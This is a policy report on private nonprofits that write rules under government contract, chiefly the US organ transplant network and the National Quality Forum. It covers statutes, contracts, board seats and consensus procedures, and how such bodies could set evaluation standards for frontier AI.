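# Private standard-setting bodies under government contract, and how they could set evaluation and safety standards for frontier AI

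## What a standard-setting body under government contract is

A contracted standard-setting body is a private organisation, usually a nonprofit, that writes standards or rules for others under a contract with a government agency. The American system for allocating donated organs is a clear example. When someone dies and leaves a usable kidney, a local procurement organisation enters the donor's details into a national computer system, which ranks the patients on the waiting list by medical compatibility and criteria specific to each organ. The transplant programme with the highest-ranked patient gets the first offer and generally has an hour to answer; if it declines, the next programme has thirty minutes. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), rather than Congress or a federal agency, writes the detailed ranking criteria. From 1986 until recently, a single nonprofit, the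 United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), ran the OPTN under contract with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). According to *Organ Transplantation* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, surgeons performed 41,119 transplants from deceased donors in 2024, more than 100,000 people were on the waiting list in May 2025, and about 13 people die each day waiting.

### Three conditions

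A standard-setting body under government contract meets three conditions. It is private, with its own board and with staff who are not civil servants. It decides the content of rules that people outside the organisation must follow or have strong reason to follow, so an association's bylaws for its own meetings do not count. And it holds a government contract to write these rules. The contract need not involve payment, but it must cover the rule-writing itself, not just a related service.

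UNOS met all three conditions for decades. So did the National Quality Forum (NQF), a nonprofit that endorsed measures of health care quality, such as hospital readmission rates, under a contract with HHS until another contractor took over. Other organisations drafted many of those measures, but the NQF still counts as a norm-writer because it decided which ones to endorse.

The second condition is close to a test in Brookings' *Public Policymaking by Private Organizations*, which counts a private group's rule as public policy if it is authoritative, reaches people beyond the group's own members and has a substantial impact. One check on impact in the book is whether government would have had to make the rule if the private group had not, as it plainly would have for organ allocation.

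### Five activities that people confuse

Discussions of "safety bodies" tend to conflate five jobs: writing standards, running evaluations, auditing, licensing assessors and enforcing. A microwave oven in an office kitchen illustrates all five. A committee at UL (formerly Underwriters Laboratories) writes the standard, which specifies how hot the casing may get and how to measure it. A technician evaluates one model of oven by putting it through the test and recording the result. An inspector then audits the manufacturer by visiting the factory to check that it is still building the oven that was tested. The audit examines the company's conduct more than the product. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, licenses assessors by deciding which laboratories may certify electrical equipment for workplaces. The same agency enforces when it penalises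 an employer for using uncertified equipment.

One organisation can do several of these jobs. The OPTN writes allocation policy and reviews whether hospitals and procurement organisations follow it. It can put a member on probation, but it can only recommend that the Secretary of HHS impose the heaviest penalty, exclusion from the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid.

The distinction between assessors and standard-writers matters because they fail in different ways. Before the financial crisis of 2007, the three largest credit-rating agencies, which are assessors, gave their safest grades to bundles of very risky mortgages. Brookings traces this to a conflict of interest: the companies that issue securities pay the raters and can shop around for the best grade. Brookings also partly blames a standard-writer, the Governmental Accounting Standards Board, for Detroit's cuts to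 its employees' pensions in 2014, because the board had been slow to write rules that would help ensure adequate funding. Changing how assessors are paid would not have helped those pensioners.

### How private rules acquire public force

Most private standards start out voluntary. They usually become compulsory when a government regulation or purchasing contract refers to them, according to the National Research Council's *Standards, Conformity Assessment, and Trade* (1995). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote its boiler code in 1914 because badly made boilers kept exploding, and such references have since made large portions of the code mandatory in the United States and many other countries. Congress expanded the practice in 1996 by telling federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies. Between 1998 and 2011, agencies replaced 3,579 government standards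 with private ones, according to Brookings.

Incorporation by reference and contract are two of several routes. They differ in what makes people obey the rule and in who can overrule the private body.

| Route | Example | Why people follow the rules | Who has the final word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | OPTN (organ allocation) | Hospitals and procurement organisations must follow OPTN rules to take part in Medicare and Medicaid | HHS, which can order the OPTN to halt or revisit a policy |
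| Incorporation by reference | National Electrical Code | State and local building codes cite the private text | The legislature or agency that cites the text, and can change what it adopts |
| Official recognition | Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepts FASB's standards as the basis for company accounts | The SEC, which can override FASB |
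| Statutory supervision | FINRA (securities brokers); NERC (power grid) | A statute lets the body make binding rules for its industry | The SEC for FINRA and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission for NERC; rules generally need their approval |
| European standardisation request | Standards that the European Commission asks European standards organisations to write | A company that follows the standard enjoys a legal presumption of compliance | The Commission, which decides whether to publish the standard's reference officially |

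On paper, then, a public authority has the final say in every row, though it may not use that power. In the organ case, *The Public Administration of Organ Allocation* (Strosberg and Gimbel, 2002) examined a running controversy over who has the final say on allocation policy. A recent episode suggests that the government does. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the part of HHS that oversees the OPTN, reports in *A Year in Review* (2026) that it directed the OPTN to pause work on a new allocation method until the network had completed corrective work. This shows that HRSA can halt work on a rule, but not that it could write a better one itself, and a government that cannot draft a replacement still depends on its contractor.

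A contract also has an end date, which the other routes mostly lack. HRSA's current contract extension with UNOS (2026) consists of up to four three-month periods, each at HRSA's sole discretion, and ends no later than 29 December 2026. The SEC has no comparable date by which it must decide whether to keep FASB.

### Borderline cases

FASB meets the first two conditions but not the third. It is private and writes the accounting standards that American companies use, but it has no government contract to do so. Its authority comes from the SEC's recognition, and fees from listed companies fund much of its work. The practical result still looks much like that of a contract. According to *Rethinking Private Ordering* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, accounts that follow these standards generally satisfy the disclosure requirements of the federal securities laws.

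ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, is harder to classify. It held a contract with the US Commerce Department from 2000 to 2016, and it wrote norms for others, such as rules on who may run a new domain ending and what sellers of domain names owe their customers. But the contract covered the upkeep of the internet's central registries (the master list of domain endings and the top-level blocks of numerical addresses), not policymaking. Sellers of domain names followed ICANN's policies because they had signed agreements with ICANN, and the policies stayed in force when the government contract lapsed in October 2016. ICANN therefore wasn't quite a standard-setting body under government contract, although the contract gave the government leverage over it, and a looser agreement with the same department, which ran until 2009, came closer to covering policy.

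The Cyber AB fails the second condition. The Defense Department requires many of its suppliers to show that they protect sensitive information, and this nonprofit accredits the private assessors who check them. It works under a contract for which the department pays no fee, but that does not disqualify it. It fails because the department and the government's own standards agency write the security requirements, while the Cyber AB decides who may assess suppliers against them. Its code of conduct for assessors is a norm for others, but a minor part of its work.

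Consultants who help an agency draft its own rules also fall outside the definition, because the agency issues the rules in its own name and answers for them. But these consultants can do much of the work. Bridget Dooling and Rachel Potter, in reports collected in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Series on Contractors in Rulemaking*, found contractors doing a wide variety of rulemaking tasks, in some cases extensively, though one person they quote could think of no instance in which a contractor did more than clerical work. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) reminds agencies that federal law forbids them to contract out "inherently governmental functions". For work that comes close to that line, its *Contractors in Rulemaking* recommends that agencies generally disclose who the contractor is and what it did. If officials only sign what a consultant has written, the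 consultant differs from a contracted standard-setting body mostly in form, and outsiders would need that disclosure to notice.

Even the OPTN, which clearly met all three conditions before 2024, now meets them only if its board and contractors count as a single body. HRSA's *August 2024 OPTN Update* (2024) announced a contract to support a newly incorporated OPTN board, separate from UNOS. The contractor, a nonprofit called the American Institutes for Research, then held a national election for all 35 seats, which it describes in *Enhancing Accountability and Performance of the Organ Transplant System*. UNOS still maintains the matching software but no longer supports the policy committees, and in July 2026 HRSA (2026) awarded a further contract for that support. The people who vote on organ policy are therefore no longer part of the organisation that holds the main contract, and several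 contractors supply their staff and systems.

### Why governments choose private rule-making

David Weimer, a political economist at the University of Wisconsin, has followed the OPTN for about three decades. In *The Puzzle of Private Rulemaking* (2005), he gave three reasons why a government might leave such decisions to a private body: expertise, flexibility and the avoidance of blame.

The argument from expertise is that the people who do the work know things that agencies don't. An agency normally fills gaps in its knowledge by appointing an advisory committee, whose advice it can ignore. Weimer (2010), in *Stakeholder governance of organ transplantation*, contrasts this with what he calls stakeholder rulemaking, where government delegates the authority itself to the affected parties. These parties often have relevant knowledge from practice, some of it tacit. Weimer observed more than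 100 OPTN committee meetings between 2021 and 2023, and *Negotiating Values* (Weimer 2025) reports that he was impressed by how the committees used both expertise and open argument about values. His reservation is that the arrangement gives substantial influence to member organisations that contributed to a serious problem, the large number of organ offers that transplant programmes turn down.

The claim that private regulation is flexible has held up less well. In 2005 Weimer presented private regulation as a way for experts to make decisions quickly, but representatives of five of the six transplant associations GAO interviewed said that the OPTN takes too long to make policy. In 2018 the OPTN approved a new framework that would weigh all the factors in a patient's priority at once, but by December 2025 it had put the framework into effect only for lungs. Board representatives blamed, among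 other things, the need for members to reach consensus and the required public comment period. Much the same safeguards slow agencies down, so a private body that adopts them to gain legitimacy should expect to lose some of its speed.

The third reason is that delegation helps legislators avoid blame. There are not enough organs, so every allocation rule leaves some legislators' constituents worse off, and a legislator who has delegated the rule can say that someone else made the decision. Weimer infers this motive from legislators' incentives, which is probably the best anyone can do, since legislators seldom admit to avoiding blame. Delegation seems to keep the subject away from them only until something goes badly wrong. Congress rewrote the terms of the OPTN's contracts in 2023, and in July 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing on how the network had handled allegations about a procurement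 organisation serving Kentucky.

All three reasons assume that government makes the choice. *The Business of Standards and the Limits of Government*, a conference paper on the history of American standard-setting, instead describes government losing the work to private groups. When Congress created the Bureau of Standards in 1901, the bureau's leaders expected to play a key role in setting the nation's standards. They met intense resistance, and a private rival, the American Engineering Standards Committee, eventually took over the work. In the paper's account, business interests secured the power to set their own standards during the New Deal, just as the federal government was growing in almost every other respect. A private body's control over a field's standards is therefore weak evidence that officials ever weighed the alternatives.

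### Frontier AI, evaluations and CAISI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because the most capable models change over time, laws and bills define the category by measurable proxies: the amount of computation used in training, the size of the developer, or what the model can do. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, starts from models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

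An evaluation of such a model is a structured test of its capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. A capability test might give the model a set of computer-hacking tasks and count how many it completes. A behaviour test might give it an assignment in a simulated office and record whether it does anything that nobody authorised. A safeguard test might have skilled people try to get the model to give instructions that its developer trained it to withhold. A model can do well on one test and badly on another, and whether a high score on the hacking test is good or bad depends on who will have access to the model.

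The US government's own AI testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI evaluates frontier models, in part under voluntary agreements with their developers, and helps develop guidelines and methods for testing. Of the five activities, it runs evaluations and contributes to standards, but those agreements do not give it the power to license or enforce. Because CAISI is a government office, it fails the first condition for a contracted standard-setting body, though it could be the agency that contracts with one.

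## How law, contract and bylaws create the body

A contracted standard-setting body rests on three layers of text. A statute orders a government department to get certain work done, lists the duties and often limits who may carry them out. A contract hires an organisation to do that work for a stated period and price. The body's own bylaws then settle how it runs itself. Departments often add regulations that fill in the statute, and these rank just below it. For the organ network, the OPTN, the division looks like this:

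| Text | Who can change it | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Statute (42 U.S.C. 274) | Congress | The network's duties, the groups on its board, who may operate it |
| Regulation (42 CFR Part 121) | HHS, normally after public comment | Board quotas, membership, the Secretary's review of policies |
| Contract | HHS and the contractor | Tasks, price, duration |
| Bylaws | The OPTN board | Board size, voting procedures, standing committees |

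### When the texts conflict

When two texts conflict, the one higher in the table prevails. HHS explained how this rule applies to bylaws when it issued the organ regulation, in the Federal Register's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network* (1998). The contractor, UNOS, was a private corporation with its own bylaws and membership conditions, separate from the OPTN's. Those conditions bound only organisations that chose to join UNOS. UNOS could not use them to make joining the OPTN harder, and they gave way wherever they conflicted with the regulation or the contract. Outsiders could easily miss the distinction because, according to an archived OPTN page, one 41-member board served both organisations.

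The same order limits the OPTN's policies. HHS gave clinical laboratories as an example. After a long public comment process, it had decided not to require laboratory directors to have the highest possible academic qualifications, because the evidence did not show that good performance required them. If the OPTN told hospitals to use only laboratories whose directors met a higher standard, the policy would not bind members unless the Secretary approved it. The OPTN could still recommend the higher standard or petition HHS to change its regulation.

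A contractor can also argue that the contract conflicts with the statute. UNOS tried this in 2018, when HHS published the terms for the next OPTN contract. It protested to GAO, which rules on bidders' complaints, that the terms contradicted the organ statute and regulations and would force it to change its organisation. GAO denied the protest in *United Network for Organ Sharing* (2018). The statute's precedence over the contract therefore did not help UNOS, and HHS remained free to ask for a different kind of contractor.

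The top two rows do not match. The eCFR's *The OPTN* shows that the regulation still requires the OPTN to be a "private, not-for-profit entity", although Congress removed that requirement from the statute in 2023. The two can coexist for now because the statute allows other kinds of operator but does not require one. If they directly conflicted, the statute would override the regulation.

### The organ network's statute and regulation

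When Congress debated the National Organ Transplant Act in 1984, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) already ran an organ-sharing network. The Congressional Research Service's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* (2025) reports that Carolyn Davis, who ran the agency in charge of Medicare, opposed federal funding for a new network because UNOS already met the need. Every version of the bill made the network a private nonprofit. The final Act required the Secretary of Health and Human Services to provide for it "by contract" and capped the contract at $2 million a year. Congress raised the cap to $7 million in 2008.

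The statute states the network's duties in general terms. The network must keep a national waiting list, run a computer system that matches organs to patients, and set membership criteria and medical criteria for allocation, on which the public may comment. Small changes in the statute's wording can substantially change the network's task. In 1984 Congress told the network to help distribute organs that nobody could use locally. It removed that limit in 1988, and in 1990 it told the network to help distribute organs "nationwide" and "equitably among transplant patients". Congress left the network to work out what equitable distribution required.

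Since Congress amended it in 2023, the U.S. Code's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network* has let the HHS Secretary use grants and cooperative agreements as well as contracts, and make awards to public or private entities. It also requires HHS to keep the awards for operating the network separate from the award for supporting its board. The board must still include representatives of organ procurement organisations, transplant centres, voluntary health associations and the general public, but the statute sets no proportions.

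The proportions come from the regulation, which took effect only in March 2000. Until then, only the statute and the contract governed the network. HHS had issued a version of the regulation in 1998, but UNOS and others in the transplant field objected, partly to the Secretary's power over policies, and Congress twice postponed it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the amended version changed the Secretary's role from a main participant in policymaking to a reviewer of policies the board had already adopted.

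The regulation requires about half of the board to be transplant surgeons or physicians, and at least a quarter to be transplant candidates, recipients, organ donors or family members. Members of this second group may not work for, or have a similar relationship with, transplant centres, procurement organisations or certain other interested parties, but the board can waive that ban for up to half of them. A board of 35 must include at least nine patients, donors and relatives, but four of those nine could have such ties, so the regulation guarantees only five seats, or one in seven, to members of this group without them.

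Other committees need only one patient, donor or family member. The regulation leaves the size of the board to the OPTN. The OPTN's bylaws, in *Article III. Board of Directors* (2004), repeated the federal quotas and set the board at 34 to 41 members.

The Secretary's power of review covers every policy that the board wants to make enforceable, including allocation policies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network*, the board sends HHS each proposal at least 60 days before it plans to put it into effect. If the proposal is significant, the Secretary refers it to an advisory committee and publishes it for public comment. The Secretary then decides whether it is consistent with the Act and the regulation. If it is not, the Secretary may direct the OPTN to revise it. If the revision is late or still inconsistent, the Secretary may, after consulting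 the committee again, take whatever other action seems appropriate. A Secretary who merely prefers a different formula for allocating kidneys therefore needs a legal objection to the proposed one, but this may not be hard to find because the law's goals, such as equity and the best use of organs, are broad.

Anyone may also send the Secretary written criticism of an OPTN policy or practice without going through the board, and the Secretary may respond by ordering a revision. The policy normally stays in force in the meantime.

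### How voluntary policies bind hospitals

Joining the OPTN was optional at first. In 1986 Congress required every hospital that transplants organs to belong to the OPTN and follow its "rules and requirements" in order to take part in Medicare and Medicaid. The Social Security Administration's *Hospital Protocols for Organ Procurement and Standards for Organ Procurement Agencies* reproduces the provision. A hospital that does not comply could lose all its Medicare and Medicaid payments, including those for care unrelated to transplants. HHS acknowledged in the 1998 preamble that, as a practical matter, a transplant hospital's survival depends on following these rules.

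HHS had already narrowed what counts as a rule, however, by announcing in 1989 that no OPTN policy would be legally binding for this purpose until the Secretary approved it. Under the hospital regulation in the eCFR, a hospital is out of compliance only if the Secretary has formally approved a decision to exclude it from the network. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary had approved none of the OPTN's current policies as of February 2025, so HRSA regarded them all as voluntary. Medicare's penalty therefore backs the duties written into the federal regulation itself, such as supplying data, but does not directly back the criteria that decide who is offered a kidney.

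Hospitals mostly follow those criteria anyway, and in 1998 HHS described compliance with the voluntary policies as excellent. The matching software is probably the main reason. The regulation requires a procurement organisation to run the OPTN's computer match for each organ from a deceased donor and to offer the organ according to OPTN policy. The software ranks patients by the board's criteria, whether or not the Secretary has approved those criteria. A hospital that disagrees with them has no other national list to use. Procurement organisations sometimes allocate organs out of sequence, however, and a board workgroup has been addressing this with help from the American Institutes for Research.

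Membership adds a second constraint. Under a bylaw set out in an OPTN notice, each member agrees on joining to comply with the network's bylaws and policies as well as federal law. According to the Organ Donation Alliance, the board can publicly declare a persistent offender a "Member Not in Good Standing". Expulsion is harder, because the regulation requires the OPTN to keep as a member every transplant hospital that participates in Medicare or Medicaid, and a hospital loses its Medicare standing only if the Secretary agrees to exclude it. Medicare also sets its own conditions for transplant centres and procurement organisations. Some are identical to OPTN policies, so a hospital that ignores one of those policies also breaks a federal condition.

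So the label "voluntary" is misleading about daily practice, although it is accurate about the legal penalty. A hospital could probably challenge an attempt by the OPTN to have it expelled for breaking an unapproved policy, but the challenge would not move its patients up the list.

### The National Quality Forum's statute

The NQF owed its official role to a section that Congress added to the Medicare law in 2008. The U.S. Code's *Contract with a consensus-based entity regarding performance measurement* requires the Secretary to keep a contract with a "consensus-based entity" and gives the NQF as an example. Because the NQF is only an example, Congress did not have to amend the law when another contractor took over.

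To qualify, an organisation must be a private nonprofit with a board and at least four years' experience of establishing national consensus standards. The board must include members who represent health plans and health care providers, consumers, and purchasers and employers, or who come from groups representing them. The organisation's membership must include people with experience of urban care, rural care, care for patients with few other options, and quality and safety. The organisation must do its work under the contract openly and transparently, and give the public an opportunity to comment. Any membership fee must not exclude people or groups with little money.

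These conditions are stricter than those in the organ statute, which no longer requires a nonprofit and has never set a minimum number of years' experience. But the quality statute has no equivalent of the organ regulation's quotas for board seats. A large board with two consumer representatives would appear to meet its terms, whereas the OPTN must fill a quarter of its seats with patients, donors and relatives.

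Congress also wrote most of the contract's deliverables into the statute. The contractor must recommend national priorities for measurement, endorse measures, and ensure that endorsed measures are updated or retired as evidence changes. It must convene stakeholder groups to advise on which measures the government should use. By 1 March each year, it must send Congress and the Secretary a report that covers its finances, its committee rosters and its members' conflicts of interest. Congress can also steer the agenda. From the end of 2020 to the end of 2023, it required the Secretary to give priority to the endorsement of measures on maternal illness and death, though it didn't dictate which measures should pass.

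### The path of one quality measure

Suppose a research group designs a measure of how many patients with heart failure return to hospital within 30 days of going home. It submits the measure to the contractor, with a definition of which patients count and evidence that the figure reflects quality of care.

The contractor decides whether to endorse the measure. By statute, it must consider whether the measure is evidence-based, reliable, valid, feasible to collect and report, and relevant to better health, and whether people who deliver care can act on the result. It must also consider whether the measure responds to differences between patients, including health status, language, race or ethnicity, and income. These differences matter for readmissions, because a hospital with many poor patients may see more of them return for reasons it can't control. A measure that ignores this may penalise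 hospitals for the patients they serve.

The endorsed measure enters a Medicare programme only if the Secretary selects it under another section of the Medicare law, 42 U.S.C. 1395aaa-1. By 1 December each year the Secretary publishes a list of the measures under consideration. The contractor convenes groups of organisations that are interested in the measures or affected by them. The public may nominate members and comment on the choice of members. By 1 February the contractor sends the groups' advice to the Secretary, who must consider it before deciding which measures to propose in Medicare's regulations. If the Secretary adopts the readmission measure in those regulations, then depending on the programme, hospitals either have to report it or may have their payments adjusted because of it.

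The Secretary can use a measure that the contractor has not endorsed, but must publish a rationale in the Federal Register. The Secretary can also decline to use an endorsed measure, and does not have to publish a rationale for doing so. The advisory groups may consider measures that have never gone through endorsement, if the Secretary uses them or proposes to. An organisation that fails to get its measure endorsed therefore loses an advantage, but it can still try to persuade the government directly.

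The OPTN's output comes close to binding rules, while the NQF's was advice, because of what happens if the Secretary does nothing. An organ policy goes into the matching software and starts to move patients up and down the list. A quality measure stays on a list of endorsed measures, which private insurers may adopt but Medicare does not. The Secretary has the authority to decide otherwise in both cases, but with organs that means stopping a policy that practitioners have spent months or years negotiating, while with quality measures the Secretary can simply choose something else.

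### What levers a contract gives the government

A contract gives a department several ways to influence a private body that it could not easily use on an independent one. The first is the contract's length. GAO described the OPTN contract on offer in 2018 as one year followed by four one-year options, so each year HHS could decline to extend it without having to prove misconduct. For quality measurement, Congress limited this choice by fixing the contract at four years and allowing renewal only after another round of bidding.

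A short contract term is useful only if the department can manage without the contractor. UNOS won the 2018 competition for a five-year term that would have ended in late 2023. Yet in December 2025 HHS was still modifying the same contract to continue UNOS's support, at a cost of $48,673,464, according to SAM Daily's federal contract notice *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN)* (2025).

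The department also decides which tasks to buy, and it can add tasks, remove them or divide them among several contractors. HigherGov's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN)* (2025) lists the collection of official OPTN data among the tasks that UNOS kept that December. Changes in the contracts can also force changes in the bylaws. Once the OPTN board had its own nonprofit, INVEST, the board's executive committee proposed revising all of the bylaws. OPTN's *Revised Bylaws and Management and Membership Policies* (2024) was open for public comment for two weeks.

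HHS had less financial leverage over the contractor than the size of the contract suggests. The 2018 award had a ceiling of $277,182,978, according to SAM Daily's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network* (2018), or about $55 million a year. But the statute still capped what HHS could provide under the contract at $7 million a year, according to the U.S. Code's *Organ procurement and transplantation network* (2021). Most of the rest presumably came from the fee that hospitals paid to put each patient on the waiting list. A contractor funded by fees from the organisations it makes rules for has less reason to fear that the government will withhold payment, although the Secretary had to approve the fee. In February 2026, Congress increased the government's leverage by authorising the Secretary to collect the fees, which now go into an HHS account, and to distribute them to the network's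 operators as far as appropriations laws permit. That authority expires in February 2029.

Competition for renewal should give a contractor its strongest reason to do the work well, but it was weak in the organ network for decades. HHS noted in 1998 that recent rounds had produced no effective competitor to UNOS. Twenty years later, according to a Washington Post report excerpted by GovForum, bidders had to show three years of managing projects of similar scope and complexity in organ transplantation. Two would-be rivals could not meet this condition and argued that only UNOS could. Asking about experience is reasonable when a mistake can deprive a patient of an organ, but if only one organisation has ever done the work, the condition protects that organisation. The quality statute's requirement of four years' experience poses a similar risk, but a smaller one, because experience with any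 national consensus standards counts.

Who owns the data and software determines whether a new contractor can take over. The organ regulation requires the OPTN to give the Secretary any data the Secretary requests, and it allows the Secretary to publish that data when doing so serves the public interest. It does not settle who owns the matching software. A department that wants to be able to replace its contractor has to use the contract to obtain either ownership of the software or a licence that a successor can use. Otherwise, the winner of the next competition has to build a new system or buy the old one from the previous contractor.

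As a last resort, the government can terminate the contract. Federal contracts ordinarily allow this for the government's convenience as well as for poor performance, usually with some payment to the contractor. Termination is harder to carry out in the organ network because the statute obliges the Secretary to provide for the network's continued operation. If HHS dismisses an operator, someone must still match organs that same night. A contractor can also fight back in ways that a government office can't. UNOS took a dispute with HHS to the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears contractors' claims against federal agencies. According to CBCA's *United Network for Organ Sharing v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), the board closed the case in May 2026 after the two sides settled.

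### What only a statute can do

A contract binds only the parties who sign it, so HHS could not have made hospitals follow UNOS's allocation policies just by paying UNOS to write them. The pressure on hospitals came from the Medicare law of 1986. Likewise, the quality measures affect hospitals only because other parts of the Medicare law allow the Secretary to demand reports and adjust payments. Without such a law, a department could pay a contractor to write good standards but would have to rely on voluntary adoption.

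Contracts also bind the government less firmly than statutes do. A new administration can let an optional contract lapse, but a Secretary whom Congress has ordered to keep one in effect needs Congress to change the law. That order has little effect without funding. Congress has funded the quality work through a series of separate transfers from Medicare's trust funds, and these transfers must also cover related work by HHS and others. The largest were $30 million a year from 2015 to 2017, and the smallest was $1,665,000 for less than three months in late 2019. As of October 2025, the Code provided for transfers only through September 2025, although the duty to have a contract had no end date.

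## Seats, votes and consensus

Statutes and contracts only partly determine who sits on a standards committee, and they often leave open how many members must agree. The quality statute, for instance, names the groups that the contractor's board must include but sets no voting threshold. The organisation decides the rest, and its choices can change the outcome. The same 20 people, casting the same votes, can adopt a safety rule under one threshold and reject it under another.

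### Four grounds for a seat

People get seats on such committees on four grounds. Experts are there because they know the subject, like a statician who can tell whether a hospital's readmission rate reflects its care or only its patients. Members with an affected interest, such as a hospital manager or a patient waiting for a kidney, are there because the standard will help or harm them or the organisation that sent them. Regional members represent a place. In the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, one recognised standards body represents each country (Updegrove 2006, *Standards Stakeholders*). Members for the general public have no special stake and are there to consider everyone else's interests.

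These grounds conflict when one person holds several of them. A transplant surgeon on an organ committee knows more than most people about which patients can wait. But her hospital gains or loses organs under every allocation rule, and a rule that sends kidneys farther away may leave fewer for her region. When she argues that long journeys damage kidneys, the other members, and perhaps the surgeon herself, can't easily tell whether she is speaking as an expert, a hospital employee or a resident of her region.

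One answer is to classify members by who pays them. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit that accredits American standards developers, usually does this, so a researcher at an AI company counts as industry even if she designed the best available test of a model's hacking skills. Battelle, the nonprofit that took over the NQF's contract in 2023, seats people on its endorsement committees as individuals. Organisations cannot hold those seats, though their staff can, and members must disclose their interests, according to *Get Involved*, a page from the Partnership for Quality Measurement, the programme Battelle runs for this work. The OPTN combines quotas with a partial ban on ties to the industry.

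Classifying members by employer shows where their interests lie, but it treats an employee who thinks independently as her company's delegate. If members sit as individuals instead, she can speak for herself, but her colleagues have to work out how far her salary shapes her judgment. Excluding everyone with ties to the companies that the standard covers would avoid both problems, but in a young field most of the people who know the subject may work for those companies.

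### The formal tests

The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) lists five attributes of the voluntary consensus bodies whose standards federal agencies must generally use. ANSI's *Essential Requirements* turns much the same list into working rules that standards developers must follow for their standards to become American National Standards. ANSI (2025) published the current edition, and ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that it remained in effect unchanged.

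| Attribute | Federal test (OMB) | What ANSI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part without discrimination, under transparent procedures | No undue financial barriers; a vote cannot depend on membership of any organisation |
| Balance | A broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates | Historically, no category holds more than a third of the seats for a safety standard, or a majority for other standards |
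| Due process | Public procedures, adequate notice, time to study drafts, access to others' objections, a fair way to resolve conflicts | The developer must try to resolve each relevant objection and give the objector its reasons |
| Appeals | Impartial handling of procedural appeals | A prompt written decision; any fee must be reasonable, with a way to request a waiver |
| Consensus | General agreement, but not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections | More than a simple majority; in ANSI's example, most members vote and two-thirds of those voting approve, leaving out abstentions |

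Consensus in this sense requires more than a vote. The standards developer must report any unresolved objection to the whole committee, whose members may then change their votes. A losing party can appeal on the ground that the committee never considered its objection. The developer may also allow appeals on the ground that the committee reached the wrong answer, but it doesn't have to.

The balance requirement is less strict than the table suggests. ANSI can approve a different formula, and a developer that does not meet the historical limits without such approval must try to recruit more widely but may not succeed. Nobody has to test whether one interest dominates the process unless a party with a direct stake claims in writing that it does. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) reports that "balance" has no generally accepted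 definition and that practice varies among standards bodies, sometimes dramatically.

The effect of a balance requirement depends on how a body draws its categories. ANSI asks standards developers to consider at least producers, users and a general interest category, which is only for people whose interests no other category covers. A frontier AI committee might reasonably separate model developers, the cloud companies that rent them computers and the firms that build products on their models. Each group could hold six of 20 seats without exceeding a third, and together they would hold 18. ANSI forbids creating categories to avoid the balance requirement, but it might allow these three because they have a genuine business rationale.

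Balance can also matter in court. Contreras (2019) describes a lawsuit that NSS Labs, a tester of security software, brought against the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). A 2004 law shields standards developers from the strictest form of antitrust liability, under which a court condemns certain agreements between competitors without examining their effects. The law's definition of a standards developer requires a balance of interests. In June 2019 the Justice Department argued that the court should not yet dismiss the claims under that form of liability, because whether AMTSO met the definition was a question of fact. The dispute is close to the AI case because AMTSO's standards covered software testing. Rival AI developers who write test standards together would have a legal reason to include other interests.

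Agencies have some discretion in applying these tests. OMB tells an agency to consider how far a standards body showed the five attributes, along with other factors such as how well the standard protects the public. It also expects agencies to scrutinize standards for measurement and test methods less than standards that rest on less objective judgments. By that reasoning, experts have a stronger claim to seats when a committee decides whether a test gives repeatable results than when it decides what score is too dangerous.

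A government office can also run a consensus process itself. NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) sets out how its Information Technology Laboratory follows ANSI's rules to establish consensus by canvass, which is a ballot of interested parties. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, therefore already has some experience with the method.

### How the National Quality Forum decided

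Health care leaders founded the NQF in 1999 after earlier efforts to improve quality had achieved little. Its first president, Kenneth Kizer, needed a procedure that hospitals, doctors, insurers, employers and patients would all accept. *Conducting a Dissonant Symphony* (Hoflund, 2009) describes creating this procedure as one of Kizer's three critical tasks, along with defining the NQF's mission and building its base of support. The study covers one organisation and its leadership, so it can't show that the procedure selected good measures. But it suggests that a government can't get a working consensus process just by specifying one in a contract, because someone has to persuade the parties to accept it.

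Suppose the measure of heart failure readmissions from the previous section had reached the NQF in 2010. A steering committee of volunteers would have rated it against the NQF's criteria, perhaps with help from technical advisers. The public would have commented, and the NQF's member organisations would have voted. The Consensus Standards Approval Committee, which the NQF had set up in 2007, would then have decided whether to endorse it, and the board would have had to ratify its decision.

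The NQF used money from its HHS contract to hire Mathematica, a research firm, to assess this procedure. Mathematica examined administrative records from 2008 to early 2010, interviewed participants and looked at comparable organisations. According to the National Quality Forum's *NQF Response to Mathematica's Assessment of NQF's Consensus Development Process*, the firm found broad support for the process but recommended many changes. Its recommendations included setting targets for project length, reconsidering the size of committees and their mix of expertise and broad representation, and giving members more training and technical support.

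In reply, the NQF set a target of six to nine months for an average project and planned webinars to explain the process and criteria to committee members. It had already begun to commission outside statistical reviews of patient outcome measures. But it also acknowledged that its recent improvements had, overall, made the process longer. Stricter checks for conflicts of interest, for example, had made committees harder to fill. The safeguards were sensible, but they slowed the work just as new health legislation was increasing demand for measures.

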